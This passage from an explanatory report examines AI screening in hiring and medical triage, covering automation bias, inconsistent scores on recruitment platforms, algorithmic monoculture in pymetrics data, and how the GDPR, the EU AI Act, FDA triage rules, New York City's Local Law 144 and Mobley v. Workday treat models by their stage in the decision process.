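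The opposite mistake is to accept a bad recommendation. *No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 experiment by Wilson and colleagues cited in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), found that biased recommendations from language models altered people's hiring decisions. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites research in which even experienced recruiters who distrusted AI could fall back on its feedback when its recommendations were inconsistent. An employer therefore can't count on its recruiters to remove a model's bias, and has to test the model first and then how recruiters use it.

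How far recruiters depart from a ranking also depends on how many applications they have. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of smaller pools in which applicants ranked in the bottom half still reached the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time. In Aka and colleagues' first experiment, no recruiter had more than 266 applicants, and the researchers thought each recruiter could study every application in detail. The second experiment had thousands of applicants, which made that impossible.

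### The same CV with different scores

An accurate screen can still be unfair to an individual if its scores vary at random. In January and February 2026, the campaign group Privacy International tested two commercial recruitment platforms, Talenteria and Manatal, for this variation. Two staff members sent the same CV to ten identical advertisements, then did the same with a CV that ChatGPT had written from the job description (Privacy International, *Technical Annex*, 2026).

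Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* reports that one person's CV for a legal job scored from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10 on Talenteria. On Manatal, the same ChatGPT CV for a technical job scored 55% in one application and 78% in another. Talenteria's AI video interviewer scored the same scripted answers between 4.9 and 6.0.

The group then set Talenteria to reject anyone scoring below 6. Two of the ten legal applications fell below that line, so an applicant with this CV would have had roughly a 20% chance of rejection by bad luck. With only ten applications, the true chance could be from about 3% to 56%. The platform also didn't apply the rule reliably. It left both legal applications unsorted, and for the technical job it rejected two applications that scored 2.83 but not others with the same score.

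Averaging several scores for each CV would reduce this random variation, but it would not remove a consistent preference. Both platforms consistently scored the ChatGPT CVs above the human ones, even though ChatGPT had left placeholders where the degree and university should have been. Privacy International suspects that the platforms were matching keywords, since ChatGPT had copied the language of the job advertisement.

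These tests used only two people's CVs in free trial accounts, so they provide little evidence of how common the problem is, but any employer can repeat them in an afternoon with its own software and cut-off. Talenteria (2026) replied that its product supports recruiters and doesn't replace them. It has since changed its models and scoring, and recruiters can now override the score, which they couldn't do during the tests. Manatal did not respond.

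### Many employers with one screen

Random errors at least differ from one employer to the next. An applicant with a 20% chance of an unlucky rejection at each employer has less than a 1% chance of three in a row. If three employers use the same consistent model, a single mistake produces all three rejections.

Following Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) uses the term *algorithmic monoculture* for different decision makers relying on the same system. Kleinberg and Raghavan argued in 2021 that a shared model can make hiring worse overall even if it is more accurate than each employer's own judgment, and that each employer may still have good reason to adopt it.

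A small example shows how. Two employers each hire one of three applicants, who are worth 2, 1 and 0 to whoever hires them. Chance decides which employer picks first. Rankings follow the Mallows model from the shortlist example, and a recruiter working alone puts the best applicant first 63.6% of the time, while the model does so 66.5% of the time. The average value of each employer's hire is then:

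| | Employer A | Employer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both use their own recruiters | 1.294 | 1.294 |
| Only A uses the model | 1.330 | 1.280 |
| Both use the model | 1.288 | 1.288 |

Employer A gains by adopting the model. Employer B then does better by adopting it too, but both end up slightly worse off than before either adopted it. An applicant whom the first employer wrongly passes over gets a fresh assessment if the second employer uses a separate recruiter, but if both use the same model, the second employer takes the next name on the same list.

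The loss in this example is only about half a per cent, and it depends on the model being barely better than the recruiters. If the recruiters put the best applicant first only 62% of the time, both employers would do better by sharing the model. Rejected applicants have more at stake, because a shared model can repeat the same error at each job they apply for.

Bommasani and colleagues provide the first large-scale evidence from real decisions. Their data cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by one company, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a model for each job compared how they played with how the employer's existing staff played. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications, and employers typically rejected those without further review.

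Among people who applied for four jobs, 10% received no recommendation. If each job had turned away 41.8% of applicants independently, the figure would have been about 3%. Among those who applied for ten jobs, 4% received none, compared with roughly one in 6,000 under the same assumption. Even after allowing for differences in rejection rates between jobs, the researchers found more people rejected for every job than independent decisions would produce.

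Some of the overlap follows directly from shared models and data. Employers shared 42 of the models, though few people applied to two employers that used the same one. More often, different models scored the same game results, because pymetrics reused a person's results for 330 days.

None of this proves that the models were wrong about the people they rejected everywhere. Weak applicants should expect more rejections than strong ones, even from employers that don't share software, and Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of ability. They compare their results with an earlier study that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, where rejections followed the pattern of independent decisions. But that study used applications designed to be equally appealing, so differences in quality could not have made the rejections correlated. The comparison therefore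 can't show how much of the overlap comes from sharing a vendor.

A simulation addresses a different explanation, that some people would fail every screen. The researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, and every applicant received at least 52 recommendations. The risk of total rejection depended instead on how widely people applied. If they applied for jobs similar to the ones they had chosen, they needed 25 applications to bring that risk below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models had judged independently. A recommendation only gets an application in front of a recruiter, so people would need even more applications to get an interview.

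Overall figures for a shared screen can also hide gaps between groups. Across all jobs, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, above the four-fifths benchmark. But 10.6% of individual positions fell below the benchmark for Black applicants by more than chance would explain, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. An employer that relies on its vendor's overall figures could be using a model that falls below the benchmark for its own positions without knowing it.

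## Legal rules that depend on where the model sits

Most of the laws that apply to these models depend on whether the output ends a case, informs a person's decision or only changes the order of the work. Few set a minimum accuracy. An employer or hospital that moves a model to another stage can therefore come under different rules, even though the software and its error rates stay the same.

### A score that counts as the decision

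Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or other significant effects on a person (Verfassungsblog, 2023). An organisation may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents, but it must then provide safeguards, such as human review on request.

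A model that screens cases early plainly makes automated decisions, while one that advises a person late in the process seems to fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR because the person decides. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, narrowed that difference in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant scored by SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The argument for excluding SCHUFA was that it supplied only a probability, but the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

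The court relied on the German judges' description that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's other main reason, that firms could get round Article 22 if the score counted as merely preparatory. The lender would then be responsible for a decision it couldn't explain, because only SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it.

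The hiring platform whose recruiters could choose anyone but concentrated on applicants with a "pass" label would have a weak defence under this ruling.

A high rejection rate after low scores doesn't prove that people rely on the scores. Suppose recruiters reject 95% of low-scoring applicants. If they would have rejected 93% of the same people without seeing the scores, the scores made little difference, but if they would have rejected only 60%, the scores changed the outcome in about a third of cases. An employer can measure this difference by hiding the scores for a random sample of applicants.

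### The EU AI Act

The AI Act classifies a system mainly by its *intended purpose*, meaning the use its supplier describes in instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Annex III lists high-risk purposes, which include filtering job applications, evaluating candidates and triaging emergency patients. Legislators included hiring systems because they can affect people's careers and livelihoods, and emergency systems because they are used when lives are at stake. Medical devices that need outside certification become high-risk under a separate rule.

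The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the purposes in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other regulated products. Legislators made the change because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

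Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An employer could therefore install a résumé screen in November 2027 and use it for years without having to follow these rules.

#### Human sign-off and the four exceptions

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, give the Commission's non-binding reading of the AI Act. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), the guidelines say that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, because it can't change the system's purpose. A résumé scorer is therefore in the same class whether it rejects applicants itself or advises a recruiter.

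Article 6(3) makes exceptions for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm. To qualify, a system has to do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of a completed human activity
- detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment.

According to the Act's recitals, software that only adds to work a person has already finished carries less risk, and preparatory file handling has very little effect on the assessment that follows. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, notes that the draft guidelines call for a narrow interpretation of all four exceptions because the exceptions limit rules meant to protect fundamental rights.

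ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* reports that an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically evaluating someone from their personal data, for example by predicting their performance at work or their health. Nearly every model that scores applicants or patients does this, so the exceptions to high-risk status don't apply to it at any stage. A safety net that rechecks rejected applicants is therefore usually high-risk, even though it might seem to qualify as improving a completed human activity.

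The exceptions mostly cover software that handles documents without evaluating people. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a tool that organises information in CVs so that recruiters can search it. Even such a tool can act as an early screen. Suppose it extracts years of experience from 3,000 CVs but misreads one format, leaving the field blank for 150 people. A recruiter who searches for applicants with at least three years' experience won't see them.

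Cuatrecasas, another law firm, interprets the guidelines to mean that no component of a larger system qualifies for the exceptions if the system's joint outputs materially influence a decision. That would rule out the exceptions for a supplier that sells extraction and ranking together, but perhaps not for a recruiter who types into a separate search box. An employer that changes an exempt tool's purpose so that the tool becomes high-risk can become subject to the supplier's legal obligations.

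#### The duty about automation bias

Article 14 of the Act requires suppliers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand, override and stop them. Suppliers must also enable those people to stay aware of automation bias. This duty mainly concerns models that advise late in the pipeline, where a person can still reject the output.

Awareness is a weak safeguard by itself. In the Pakistani trial, flawed recommendations lowered the doctors' scores even though the doctors had been trained in AI. Article 14 sets no limit on how often reviewers may follow wrong advice. It also doesn't require a person to check every case, so a model used as an early screen can comply if other forms of oversight are adequate.

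### Radiology software in the United States and Europe

The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) created a device class, 21 CFR 892.2080, that depends on where the software sits in the reading process. Software in this class may alert clinicians to urgent scans, but it may not mark a location in the original image or remove cases from the reading queue. The usual reading process remains the default for every case. The class began with a 2018 decision on Viz.ai's ContaCT, and the eCFR still listed the class in mid-2026.

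The FDA puts triage software of this type in Class II, its middle category. Makers have to show that the software triages effectively, for example by shortening the time before someone reads a flagged scan. A product that closed normal scans without a reader would not qualify as this type of device. If it fit no other existing type, it would automatically fall into Class III, which requires full premarket approval, unless the FDA reclassified it.

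The FDA's list of risks includes harm from re-ordering. A missed urgent scan can delay treatment, and an alert for one patient can push back other patients' scans. But a rule against removing cases can't guarantee that a doctor reaches every one, as the earlier queue example showed.

Another listed risk is that clinicians will use triage alerts to help them diagnose. Something similar happened in the American study of lung-clot software, where nearly all alerts arrived too late to change the reading order. A hospital that buys queue software therefore needs to check when alerts arrive, because late alerts serve as diagnostic advice, and software used that way needs different testing.

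In 2025, Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt new triage and detection products from premarket review if the maker already had clearance for a similar one. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025) explains that one factor in such requests is whether users would readily notice changes that make a device less safe. Harrison.ai argued that radiologists would notice such changes.

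The FDA refused the 510(k) exemption on 1 April 2026, as Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. It said a wrong output may do harm before the true diagnosis is known. For instance, a doctor often can't tell a correct flag on a screening mammogram from a false one without a biopsy. The agency also found that a maker's success with one device was poor evidence about its next device. It had put on hold every application that it later cleared under one product code, in each case partly because of problems with performance tests or results. Many of the makers had earlier clearances.

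Europe now allows a model to be the only reader of some scans, which the American triage class excludes. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced an EU certificate for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*). The certificate covers organised screening programmes but not women with symptoms, and at least one radiologist must read each of the remaining scans. Vara credits the approval more to the safety system around the model than to the model itself.

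Constantin points out that the company's main study tested a different mode. In that study, the German one described earlier, radiologists still read the scans tagged normal, and Eisemann and colleagues only modelled leaving them unread.

### New York City's test

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion when employers screen people for jobs or promotions. The city's rules define this as relying on a tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule conclusions reached by other means, including by people. An employer using such a tool needs an independent bias audit from the past year and must publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants.

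An early screen that rejects people on a score clearly meets this test. With a late adviser, the test depends on the score's weight, which is a poor measure of influence. Suppose an employer gives equal weight to a résumé score, a language test and a model's score, each out of 100. Résumé scores all lie between 90 and 95, language scores between 88 and 92, and the model's scores between 20 and 90. A ten-point gap in the model's score is larger than any difference in the other two combined. The model largely determines the ranking, but the employer could argue that the law doesn't apply because no criterion has more weight than another.

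The audit compares selection rates between groups. It can reveal a disparity, but not how many suitable applicants the tool turns away.

On a plain reading, the European and New York rules treat hiring software as follows:

| Use in hiring | GDPR Article 22 | EU AI Act, from December 2027 | New York City |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Organises CV text without scoring anyone | Normally outside | Probably exempt | Normally outside |
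| Rejects applicants on a score | Allowed only under an exception | High-risk | Covered |
| Shows a score to a recruiter who decides | Depends how strongly the recruiter draws on it | High-risk | Depends on the score's weight |
| Flags rejected applicants for a second look | Normally outside, if a person makes both decisions | High-risk, because it profiles people | Covered if the flag itself overrules the recruiter |

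Under the AI Act, suppliers can predict fairly well how their systems will be classified before they sell them, but the Act puts a model that saves applicants from rejection in the same class as one that rejects them. The other two laws come closer to measuring the model's influence, though an employer may not know how much influence a score has until recruiters have used it for some time.

### Mobley v. Workday

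American discrimination law can also apply to the supplier of an early screen. Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software employers use to handle applications, alleging that its recommendation system discriminated against applicants by race, age and disability. In 2025, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California preliminarily allowed other older applicants to join the age claim (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*).

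Workday argued that it doesn't reject applicants. The judge replied that a low score could count as a recommendation not to hire, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*. The court had earlier allowed the claim that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) attributes that earlier decision partly to a wish to avoid loopholes in liability, a concern similar to the one behind the SCHUFA ruling.

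The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the bar for preliminary approval is low and that a stricter review normally follows once the parties have exchanged evidence. In the latest rulings listed in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the court refused to dismiss the claims under California law in June 2026 and refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age claims in July.

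Those age claims rest on *disparate impact*, where a practice disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intends it to. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to stop using this theory in civil rights enforcement. Private claims like Mobley's can continue.

An older Supreme Court case, *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), shows why the stage matters in such claims. About 54% of Black candidates for promotion passed a written test, compared with 80% of white candidates, and those who failed were not considered further. The employer then promoted 23% of all the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones. The court held that the favourable final result was no defence, because the test had denied individual candidates the chance to be promoted.

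### Do the rules follow the risk?

A law that applied only to final decisions would not cover most rejections in hiring. At the company Li and colleagues studied, recruiters rejected about 84,000 of 88,666 applications at the résumé stage, and interviewers rejected about 4,000 more. A model that replaced the recruiters would reject roughly 21 times as many applications as the interviewers, but a lawyer might call its work preparatory.

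The number of cases a stage ends is still an imperfect guide to harm. In the 10,000-case example, the loose early screen ends 5,945 cases, five of them wrongly. The person ends 3,776 of the rest and misses 14 true cases. The screen does less harm even though it ends more cases, but its misses are harder to find.

Requiring a person to approve each rejection may add little. If a recruiter spends ten seconds on each of 6,000 rejections, the job takes about 17 hours. At three minutes each, which might be enough to read a résumé, it takes 300 hours. The employer could describe both as human decisions. The AI Act avoids this problem because its classification of a system doesn't depend on the sign-off, and the SCHUFA ruling allows a court to look at what the sign-off changes.

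Monitoring rules could fail in a less obvious way, by missing cases that an early screen wrongly removed. Suppliers of high-risk systems must keep a plan for tracking performance after sale, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that the Commission has to issue guidance and a template for these plans by 2 September 2027. A supplier that tracked only the cases its early screen had passed would get the misleading sensitivity of 100% described earlier. The template could prevent this by requiring suppliers to regularly review a random sample of removed cases.
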